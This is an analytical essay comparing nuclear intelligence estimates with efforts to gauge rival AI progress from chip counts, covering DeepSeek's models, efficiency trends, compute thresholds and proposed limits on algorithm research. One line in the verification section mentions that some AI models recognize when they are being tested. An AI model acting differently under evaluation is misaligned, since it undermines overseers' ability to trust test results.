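Within weeks, analysts had identified the material from the debris, but not its source. On 2 November, Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, reviewed the possible sources in *The Chinese Test*, a memo to the Secretary of State, and found none very satisfactory. China might have had enough uranium for only one or two bombs if the Soviet Union had supplied it, but might soon have many bombs if it had an undetected second enrichment plant. Three weeks later, the Defense Intelligence Agency correctly concluded that the uranium came from Lanzhou. But in February 1965, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* still assumed that some other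 process must have finished the enrichment, and could not quite rule out a foreign supplier.

According to the same estimate, China was unlikely to have a deliverable thermonuclear weapon "for several years". China set off a hydrogen bomb of about three megatons on 17 June 1967, 28 months after the estimate and 32 months after its first test. The United States confirmed the explosion within hours, but reports differ on how surprised US officials were. Finney (1967), in *Peking Test Blast a Surprise to U.S*, reported for The New York Times that the test had come sooner than intelligence officials had generally predicted. UPI's *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967) quoted officials as calling it "no surprise if true". Both reports could be right if officials expected a Chinese hydrogen bomb but not that year.

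China's own leaders had not expected a hydrogen bomb that year either. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) reports that in November 1964 the minister in charge told Premier Zhou Enlai that one would probably take three to five years. On 3 February 1965, a week before the American estimate, the ministry set a target of 1968. Its scientists had not yet found an approach that worked. They had searched every issue of The New York Times and Pravda since 1945 for hints about the American and Soviet designs, and found only one sentence about a "brilliant idea" of Edward Teller's. A spy who had read every paper in the ministry that February would still have forecast the bomb for 1968 or later.

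This makes the American failure look more forgivable. It also means better spying would not always have prevented it, because even the people working on a design advance can fail to predict it.

China's seventh test, in December 1967, yielded only about 20 kilotons, and China did not announce it. Time's *Bang No. 7* suggested that either the Chinese had learned to make small bombs suitable for missiles or the test had partly failed. The State Department suspected a failure. A 1968 intelligence estimate, *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs*, judged that the test was probably meant to make a thermonuclear weapon smaller and lighter. Both could be right, since the test could have been a failed attempt at miniaturization. But an analyst who saw only the yield could have taken it for either an advance or a setback.

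### Claims that outsiders could not confirm

India and North Korea tested underground, so outsiders had little debris to analyze and relied mainly on earthquake sensors. On 11 May 1998 India said it had exploded three devices at once: a thermonuclear device of 43 kilotons, a fission bomb of 12 kilotons and a small device of 0.2 kilotons. Outsiders doubted that India had achieved the thermonuclear advance it claimed.

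Physics Today (1998) reported in July that scientists at American weapons laboratories estimated the total yield at 15 to 25 kilotons. In October, Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) described a study that used data from the network being built to monitor a test ban and estimated about 16 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009) cites another seismic study that found only 12 kilotons, no more than India claimed for the fission bomb alone. It also cites reports that American intelligence believed the thermonuclear device's second stage had failed to ignite.

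India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre replied in BARC (1998) that the two larger explosions were a kilometer apart, so their waves partly cancelled in some directions and made the total yield look too small. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed preparations at the test site, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short. Open's *Fizzle as in bombs* reports that he put its yield at 27 kilotons at most.

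| Estimate | Yield (kilotons) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| India's announcement | 55 | All three devices |
| BARC | 53–63 | All three devices |
| American weapons laboratories | 15–25 | All three devices |
| Monitoring network | 16 | All three devices |
| Study cited by Arms Control Wonk | 12 | All three devices |
| Santhanam | at most 27 | Thermonuclear device only |

The estimates differ so much partly because of how seismologists calculate yield:

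**magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield)**

The constant *a* depends on the local rock, and 0.75 is a commonly used value for the slope. BARC's corrected magnitude was 5.39, while the monitoring network's average was 5.0. That difference of 0.39 multiplies the yield by 10<sup>0.39 ÷ 0.75</sup>, or 3.3. Without the correction, BARC's 58 kilotons would be about 18, close to the foreign estimates.

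The foreign estimates and the later admission make a partial failure the more likely explanation, although BARC is right that two explosions can interfere with each other. The Hindu's *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure*, an opinion article, adds that the thermonuclear device's shaft survived undamaged and that BARC has not published the full radioactivity measurements that might settle the question. The Indian critics have their own motives, since Santhanam was arguing against signing the test ban treaty. His figure also conflicts with the foreign ones, because adding the 12-kiloton fission bomb to his maximum gives 39 kilotons, well above any of them.

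North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and most outsiders thought it had partly failed. After the third, in 2013, a station in Japan didn't detect radioactive xenon until 55 days later, too late to tell whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium. North Korea said its January 2016 test was of a hydrogen bomb, but few outsiders believed it because the yield was only around 10 kilotons. It made the same claim about its September 2017 test, which yielded 200 to 300 kilotons.

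The yield of North Korea's test made its claim to have a hydrogen bomb much more credible without proving it. Pure-fission and boosted weapons have both produced larger yields, so the weapon tested may not have had a thermonuclear stage. Before the test, North Korea also published photographs of Kim Jong Un with what it said was a hydrogen bomb for a missile. Outsiders can't tell whether that object was a working bomb or whether it was the device tested.

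Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that resembled a nuclear explosion, and many analysts suspect it was an Israeli test. A panel appointed by the White House thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion. The best public evidence about Israel's designs came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona. In 1986 he gave The Sunday Times photographs that suggested a more advanced program than most outsiders had assumed. Estimates of Israel's arsenal still depend heavily on its plutonium because there is so little other evidence.

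A state can use a simple design without testing it, as the United States did with Little Boy. A lack of tests is therefore poor evidence that a country has no bomb. It is better evidence that the country has no reliable thermonuclear weapon, because those are much harder to get right without a test.

### What a test leaves open

Burr (2000) explains in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* that seismic and acoustic measurements indicate yield, but only an analysis of debris can identify the fissile material.

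| Question | Test in the atmosphere | Contained underground test |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the yield? | Fairly clear | Estimate depends on local rock |
| Which fissile material did it use? | Clear from debris | Unknown unless gases escape in time |
| How much did the device weigh? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Would the next one work? | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

In a February 1965 estimate on China, analysts put the yield of the first test at 19 kilotons, close to the 22 usually given today, and knew that the material was uranium-235. They could not estimate the device's weight with confidence and supposed that it was large and heavy. After the 1967 hydrogen bomb test, they again had a yield within hours, but officials could only presume that the bomb was not yet small enough to deliver.

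When a state tests a missile with a live warhead, outsiders learn that the warhead is light enough for that missile to carry. China ran such a test in October 1966. The CIA still could not tell how far China was from a deployable weapon, although China was already deploying that missile. In 1972 American analysts were still saying, wrongly, that China had apparently never intended to deploy it.

Reliability is even harder for outsiders to judge. A design that works only half the time has a one in two chance of passing a single test and a one in eight chance of passing three in a row. North Korea's one very large explosion shows that it can produce such an explosion, but not that a warhead taken from storage would produce one too.

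Outsiders also cannot work out the conversion rate from the yield alone. If they had only seismic records of Little Boy and Fat Man, they might have thought the designs about equally good.

### Why a better algorithm gives off no signal

If engineers find a way to train a model with half the computation, nothing outside the data center has to change. The same chips will probably draw as much power as before, because the developer will use the saved time for other work. If the chips sit idle instead, power use falls, and from outside the program appears to be slowing down. Modern War Institute expects no equivalent of the air filters that detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 for the arrival of an AI that surpasses humans in every field, and there is none for smaller advances either.

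Secret advances of this kind have happened before. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, years before academics published it. The agency told the public only in 1997, more than two decades after its mathematicians had the idea, and no satellite or air sample could have revealed it sooner.

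Outsiders usually learn of a design advance from a product release, and the developer chooses the date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In those seven months, algorithms improved by a factor of 1.9 at the threefold annual rate, or 3.8 at the tenfold rate. An observer who judged OpenAI's methods from its products would have been behind by about that much, even if the company had made no unusual discovery.

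A release is therefore more like a state's decision to show a visitor its laboratories than like a test. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964-1996* describes such a decision. When Danny Stillman, a leading figure in American nuclear intelligence, asked a Chinese professor about a weapons facility, the professor pointed to a spot on the map far from the ones the Americans knew about and arranged a visit. Chinese officials knew who Stillman was and wanted him to see their achievements. He learned a great deal, but they had chosen what to show him.

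Even a released model may be more capable than it looks. Pruet and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can fail at a task with little computation but succeed with a lot, and the owner can afford to run it for much longer than most customers can. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that developers can keep extending a model's abilities after training, in ways they do not fully foresee.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

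DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought. Senior American officials said they were surprised too, according to Jason Ross Arnold's 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

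Outsiders had unusually good information in this case because DeepSeek published a technical report and the model's weights. It said it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They ran for 2.79 million chip-hours in total, or about 57 days. One can check whether this is plausible:

1. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion pieces of text.
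2. At 6 operations per weight for each piece of text, that comes to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
3. Spread over 2.79 million chip-hours, each chip performed about 330 trillion operations a second.
4. That is a third of the 990 trillion that Sastry and colleagues give as the H100's peak, close to the 30 percent they assume developers achieve.

The numbers are consistent with each other, though this does not prove them correct. Anyone can count the weights in a released model, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

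Much of the shock came from the low cost. DeepSeek valued the chip time for V3 at $5.6 million, and many people compared this with the entire budgets of American companies. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If those took 90 percent of DeepSeek's research compute, the share one estimate gives for OpenAI in 2024, the compute for the whole effort would have cost about $56 million.

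Some observers responded by doubting the chip count instead. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* that year, said without offering evidence that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. That would be 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using for V3, but both numbers could be true, because a company doesn't have to use all its chips in one training run. A good model shows only that the product of chip stock and conversion rate is high, so observers who are confident in their estimate of one will raise their estimate of the other.

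Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with expectations. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than the best American models of the previous year, a gap he thought was worth another factor of two in cost. On those figures, a developer could have trained V3 for an eighth of what those models cost without beating the trend. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, but his argument is easy to test against models whose training compute is known or well estimated.

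| Earlier model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3's compute | Months before V3 | Expected multiple at 3× a year | Expected multiple at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 | 21 | 6.8 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11.5 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Amodei was probably about right. Compared with GPT-4, V3 was almost exactly on the threefold trend, or a little ahead of it, since V3 is the better model. V3 was far ahead of the trend when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performs about as well, but Llama was not the most efficient model of its time because Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every weight for every word.

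The chip count is still unreliable, though. If V3 was on trend, the conversion rate had risen more than sixfold since GPT-4, and anyone still using GPT-4's rate would have badly underestimated what 2,048 chips could do. The trend also gives only a rough date by which somebody will reach a level of efficiency, and it did not show that a little-known Chinese company would be among the first.

R1 is a clearer case of a design advance that would not show up in a chip count. On a set of difficult competition math problems, V3 solved 39 percent and R1 solved 80 percent. DeepSeek released the two models less than four weeks apart, and most of the compute behind R1 had already gone into V3. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips DeepSeek had throughout would have had no reason to expect the improvement.

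In May 2024, eight months before the panic, DeepSeek released V2 and described several of the main methods it would later use in V3. It priced V2 so low that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices. A low price can reflect a subsidy, but together with the published methods it was decent evidence of better efficiency. Few people in Washington or on Wall Street seem to have noticed these warnings, just as the CIA's forecasters had ignored the reports about calcium.

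### Arnold's case against the usual proxies

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. To do that, each state has to know how close the others are. In response, Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centers, the three things states would mainly watch, are "potentially unreliable proxies" for progress. New algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much, and they are harder to see.

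He describes two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new architecture that ran on chips they already knew about. Either mistake could be disastrous if governments are ready to attack data centers based on such judgments.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1. It supports his claim that chip counts are a poor proxy, but is weaker evidence that progress is hard to observe, since DeepSeek had published most of what an analyst needed. A company that published nothing would be a better example, but outsiders would not know about its advances. Arnold recognizes that Chinese companies' open releases make them more transparent, and that American companies keep more secrets but guard them poorly.

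Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their deterrence scheme, and that inspections could improve visibility. This may be a good defense of the policy, but in making it they concede that chips and data centers are not enough to judge a rival's progress, since the scheme would otherwise have much less need of inspections.

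Pruet and colleagues list among the main uncertainties whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries "in a datacenter with minimal observability". Historically, major military advances required many people, large budgets and visible test sites, which gave rivals some warning. If AI does more of the work, rivals may see only a data center running as usual.

How visible a design advance is to outsiders probably depends on the field. Mathematics, cryptography and software need little besides computation, so an AI system could make a discovery in them without leaving any outward trace. A new alloy or submarine sensor has to be built and tested, and someone may notice the factory or the sea trials. AI research is mostly like software in this respect. A developer could use its models to find better training methods, apply them on the same chips, and reveal nothing to outsiders until it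 chose to release the result.

### Whether progress is too steady for hidden jumps

The usual reply is that AI has improved too smoothly for large surprises. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney accepts that a big algorithmic breakthrough could catch a rival off guard, but thinks it "would be surprising given the baseline trends of fairly steady progress". If that is right, an analyst can apply the current rate of algorithmic progress to every leading developer and rarely be far off.

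The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is a good test because it was a real change of method. By OpenAI's figures, the reasoning model o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a competition mathematics exam, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, solved 12 percent. If the new method was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, as Epoch AI estimates, it equalled about two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate, or one year at the tenfold rate.

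OpenAI also had some version of the method well before outsiders could use it. In November 2023, ten months before o1's release, Reuters reported that the company's researchers had made an advance in mathematical problem-solving called Q*. Reuters later linked Q* to the project that led to o1. Outsiders had heard a rumor of the advance but could not judge how much it mattered.

Two facts support the reply. The jump was much smaller outside mathematics, science and coding, so a broad average of abilities rose more smoothly, and DeepSeek matched o1 only about four months after its release. But rivals learned from o1's release that the approach worked, and that knowledge is a large part of the help a follower needs. If OpenAI had kept the model to itself, its rivals might have taken longer.

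Jumps of this size have occurred roughly once every seven years, if one counts only the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 since modern deep learning took off in 2012. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is 1 − e<sup>−3/7</sup>, or about 35 percent. Two cases are very few to base a rate on. The chance of a jump that also stays hidden for long is lower, since Google published the Transformer almost at once. But leading companies now publish less of their work and run many more experiments. A government deciding whether to rely on chip counts should not treat the risk as negligible.

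The trend also includes only models that developers have released. A company that discovers a large improvement can release it in stages, or hold it back until competition pushes it to release, and the graph will look smoother than the research progress was. Observers of Chinese nuclear tests had an easier task, because China could not reveal a three-megaton explosion gradually.

Steady progress makes a sudden surprise less likely, but it can still give a rival a large hidden lead. At the rate some researchers now estimate, a year of secrecy is enough to hide a tenfold gain in efficiency. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections have fully automated AI research taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time for rivals to act. Rivals can use that time only if they notice when the automated research begins.

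## Which judgments a count can support

An official who asks for an estimate of a rival's plutonium or chips usually wants to know something narrower than how capable the rival is, such as whether it could have a bomb yet, whether it has passed some agreed limit, whether it is ahead, or whether anything has changed since the last estimate. Each answer depends on a different assumption about the conversion rate, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others. In the table, *S* is the stock, *r* is the conversion rate and *Q* is the capability that worries the official.

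| Judgment | What has to be true | What the analyst must know about the conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| "They cannot have it yet" | Highest plausible *S* × highest plausible *r* is below *Q* | The best that anyone could do |
| "They have crossed the line" | Lowest plausible *S* × lowest plausible *r* is above *Q* | The worst that this program would do |
| "They are ahead of us" | Their *S* × *r* is larger than ours | How the two programs' rates compare |
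| "Something has changed" | *S* × *r* differs from last time | Whether the rate has stayed the same |

### "They cannot have it yet"

Nuclear analysts can often make this judgment with confidence. A state without fissile material has no bomb, however good its design is. If a state has a little, the analyst has to assume a very good design, but even the IAEA's sharpest critics would cut the agency's figures for a significant quantity only to about an eighth. A state with a hundredth of a significant quantity does not have nearly enough for a bomb by anyone's estimate.

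When the judgment has failed, analysts have usually been wrong about the stock. Baker reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under IAEA safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the standard inspections were not designed to find and missed. Part of Iraq's program ran in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Anyone who assumed that Iraq had no more material than it declared would have ruled out an Iraqi bomb with great confidence.

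The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, and 132 states had accepted them by 2021. Baker calls these powers nearly untested against secret enrichment or reprocessing plants, because no state subject to them is known to have tried to run such a plant. The agency was still determining whether it could rule out undeclared material in 60 of the 132 states.

For AI, the best possible conversion rate is unknown, and the best achieved so far keeps rising. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how quickly a ceiling can expire. The draft, from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need about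 two years to reach the ban. Few people would wait that long, so today the owner of 16 chips is effectively shut out. But better algorithms shorten the wait for a model of the same capability:

| Years from now | Wait with 16 H100s, if efficiency triples each year | Wait if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 7 days |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 18 hours |

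The wait would shrink more slowly if the best algorithms outperform others only in large training runs. It would still shrink, so a judgment that an AI program "cannot have it yet" should come with a date after which it no longer holds.

A group with few chips probably didn't train a leading model, but it may have a copy of one and enough chips to run it.

### "They have crossed the line"

To show that a program has passed a line, the analyst has to assume that the program is clumsy and find that it has passed the line anyway. A count can show this if the line is having enough material for a bomb, but not if the line is having a bomb. Iran had about ten times enough material for a bomb by June 2025. Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, about a thousand significant quantities, and its engineers could presumably turn it into weapons, but it has none because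 its government has chosen not to build them.

AI analysts have a decent lower bound on the conversion rate from chips to abilities, because anyone with enough suitable chips can run the best openly released model. So a count can show that a country has crossed any threshold at or below that model's abilities. Governments mostly worry about higher thresholds, and nobody knows how many chips those correspond to, so even an exact count wouldn't show officials where to set a limit. *The Closing Window* notes that developers cannot tell what abilities a system will have before they train it. They also cannot measure whether an existing system could drive dangerous AI development by itself.

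### "They are ahead of us"

An analyst who knows the stocks of two programs needs only the ratio of their conversion rates to rank them. The program with the larger stock is ahead unless the other program's rate is better by a factor greater than the ratio of the stocks.

Fissile material does badly on this test. France has more of it than China but far fewer warheads, mostly because of what the two governments chose to build. Chip counts can do better when the gap is large. Epoch AI estimates that roughly seven times as much recent AI compute ended up in the United States as in China. To offset that, Chinese methods would have to be about 21 months ahead of American ones if efficiency triples each year, or 10 months ahead if it rises tenfold, and hardly anyone thinks they are ahead at all. Rented and smuggled chips narrow the gap, and one Chinese company might concentrate its chips on a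 single model while American companies spread theirs around. Even so, the national ranking is fairly safe.

A chip count cannot support a ranking of AI companies. Epoch AI's median estimates give OpenAI 10 percent more compute than Google DeepMind, but if methods become three times as efficient each year, Google DeepMind could offset that difference by being about a month ahead in methods.

### "Something has changed"

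A rise in the count is a warning, but a flat count doesn't show that a program has stalled. If Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grows by more than half in a few months, its nuclear program has advanced. If an AI developer's chip count stays the same for a month, the developer may have made no progress, or it may have made a jump like DeepSeek's from V3 to R1.

Even a rise in a rival's chip count is hard to interpret, because the world's compute is growing so fast that the rival can double its chips in a year and still end up with a smaller share. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists "threshold observability" among the first limits of the nuclear analogy. Strategists often assume that great powers can see how far and how fast their competitors are moving.

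Inspectors with enough access could instead use the count to look for improvements in algorithms or data. One of the 28 verification methods that Scher lists is to test models for capability gains that known inputs do not explain. If a model does much better than expected for the compute that went into it, somebody has probably improved the algorithms or the data. Inspectors would use the chip count to estimate the compute and tests to measure the model's performance. Scher cautions that the result could only justify further investigation, since nobody can predict very accurately how a model should perform with a given amount of compute, and some models now recognize when they are being tested. The method also does not work if a developer keeps its model secret.

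### What a first bomb is worth

A count of fissile material is more useful than its errors suggest if the main question is whether a state could have any bomb at all. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue this in their June 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. They write that the first nuclear weapon has binary value: "you either have them or you don't." Even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a state's position, which is why Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, and its value depends on how well it works.

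If they are right, not knowing the weapon's design matters little in the nuclear case. Analysts might estimate that the country with 80 kg of plutonium could have 10 warheads, or 20, or 80 if they accept the most drastic cut in the IAEA's figure, but all agree that it could have at least one. They would disagree about whether a state could have a weapon only if its whole stock were close to the amount needed for one. Chip analysts have no equally simple question to ask, because there is no number of chips at which a country goes from having no useful AI to having it.

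The argument is good for a country's first bomb and much weaker for later ones. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and could not make the Soviet Union do what it wanted. It then spent decades and a great deal of money developing lighter warheads, which would be odd if the oldest design had been nearly as good. An arsenal's value jumps with the first weapon and keeps rising as the weapons become more numerous, easier to deliver and harder to destroy. An inspector in a country without nuclear weapons cares mainly about the first weapon, while an American planner looking at China cares about the later gains, which depend on design as well as numbers.

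*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that all-or-nothing thinking led to some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race and warns against applying it to AI.

### AI capabilities that might act as thresholds

Some AI capabilities may be binary too. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could be, if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Hendrycks and Khoja have a more definite candidate, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They consider it the most plausible path to dominance.

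Grace explains that people who expect sudden progress in AI sometimes have in mind a nuclear pile, which is a reactor rather than a bomb. A pile goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as more fissile material goes in, depending on how many new fissions each fission causes. For AI systems that improve themselves, a small difference in this kind of feedback decides whether anything dramatic happens. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements, the process dies out after about ten in all, but if each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces more than a hundred.

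A country that crossed such a threshold would not necessarily dominate the others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that automated military research could put the United States years or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Delaney does not think superintelligence has a discrete threshold. In Delaney's view, reaching it a week before China would not make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capability, and China would be safe if it stayed nearly level.

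Nuclear weapons also limit the value of a lead. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target, so an attacker could hardly be confident of success. They discuss a strike that is 95 percent effective. Such a strike would leave China with 31 of its 620 warheads.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply weakens the claim that AI's value must be continuous, but it gives much less support to using chip counts. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement, but nobody can calculate how many chips would start runaway feedback in AI research. That number depends on the algorithms, which a chip count leaves out. If there is a threshold, a chip count may show which programs are too small to reach it soon, but not which have reached it.

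### Lowering the quantity that triggers scrutiny

Regulators can allow for better design by acting on smaller amounts, as Baker suggests for compute thresholds. The calculation is simple:

**new threshold = old threshold ÷ (annual gain in efficiency)<sup>years</sup>**

Some laws allow for this. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in 2026 according to the Hoover Institution (2026), uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has a state agency review its definitions every year. At the threefold rate, a threshold that was right at one review would be off by a factor of three by the next.

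DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a fixed limit on training compute becomes outdated. Training it took about four times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could have matched R1 within their limit by about April 2026, fifteen months after its release.

Small models fall below a fixed threshold, but the number of models above it grows as developers use more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator who lowered the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> would then have to supervise about twice as many models, many of them unremarkable by that time. Covering only the few leading developers requires raising the threshold over time, but covering a fixed level of danger requires lowering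 it, so a single threshold cannot do both.

Lowering the unmonitored limit would also extend inspection to people nobody considers a threat, first university laboratories, then small companies, then enthusiasts with a good computer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. To preserve the two-year wait at the threefold rate, Scher and colleagues would have to cut the limit to a single H100 in about two and a half years. If a dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, equipment with the same potential as those sixteen chips would cost about $8,400 after three years.

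Small data centers would also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring has to expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start.

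The IAEA would face a much milder version of this if it lowered its significant quantities. It would need more inspections, but mainly at plants that already handle nuclear material, because few people outside the industry have any plutonium.

### Restrictions on nuclear design work

Governments can also try to stop the conversion rate from rising, and in the nuclear field they have done so in several ways.

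Test bans deny weapon designers the experiments they need. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because underground tests were hard to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear tests. It has not entered into force, though Baker finds that its signatories are thought to have complied. Its monitoring network of about 300 stations detected all six North Korean tests. A test ban does not prevent a state from building a simple first bomb, but it makes a new hydrogen bomb or a much lighter warhead risky to rely on. It therefore also keeps old conversion rates accurate for longer. But if a state manages a design advance despite the ban, outsiders lose their best evidence of it.

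Secrecy laws are meant to stop designs from spreading. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

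In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also accepted limits on certain detonation systems, neutron sources and measuring equipment, some of which it could use for other purposes with approval. But the deal did not say how anyone would check these limits on design work. Inspectors could account for Iran's uranium to the kilogram but had no comparable way to account for its software. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that his agency's tools for this part of the agreement were limited, and Russia argued that checking it was not the agency's job.

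Governments have paid scientists as well as threatening them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons researchers peaceful work so they would not sell their skills abroad.

### The case for limiting AI algorithm research

MIRI's researchers want comparable limits for AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says only that restricting algorithmic progress may become necessary, depending on how capable AI is by then. Scher and colleagues include such restrictions in their proposed treaty. States would restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or reduces the compute it needs. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Specific applications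 such as medical diagnosis and climate modeling would remain unrestricted.

Their main argument is that if a treaty caps only compute, governments must eventually monitor consumer computers or give up, because the threshold has to fall as algorithms need less compute. Steady progress would give governments warning, but a single invention like the Transformer, which Scher and colleagues credit with a 7.2-fold saving, could remove about two years of that warning at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would never constrain it.

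Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve by about 12 percent a year instead of threefold, and the limit of 16 chips would take 25 years to shrink to one instead of two and a half. Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the remaining tenth would waste less effort. Even so, a ban that many researchers broke could still cause a long delay.

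### Objections to research limits

Verification is the hardest practical problem. The 16 unmonitored H100s that Scher and colleagues would permit are enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and so for much of the research their treaty prohibits. They can reply that a discovery has limited use without a large training run, and that inspectors at the big data centers would check the code for unfamiliar methods. That reply works unless a state also has a secret data center, which Scher regards as the most difficult challenge.

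Inspectors could watch people instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they suggest interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and auditors inside the riskiest organizations. A government would find it hard to recruit dozens of famous researchers without anyone noticing. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics. The approach also assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues note that companies are automating it, and that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human experts. Once the research is automated, a violator would need only chips, not human researchers.

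The damage to civilian research would be worse than in the nuclear case. The Iran deal's restrictions affected some useful laboratory equipment, but few hospitals or businesses need to simulate a nuclear explosion. A method that halves the cost of training a general-purpose model helps hospitals, businesses and weapons laboratories. Scher and colleagues admit that their restrictions might have to be somewhat broad within AI, but hope for negligible harm outside it. That hope is hard to share if most other fields now use general-purpose models. Nuclear rules can mostly leave basic physics alone and apply to the last steps before a weapon, whereas a new idea in AI can be used directly in the next training run.

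Scher also warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The penalties might include prison, and according to a footnote in the draft treaty, states might consider extending "crimes against humanity" to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. One discouraging precedent is American export law, which treated cryptography as a munition until 1996 and held back a technology that now protects ordinary shopping and banking. A gentler precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed among themselves to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

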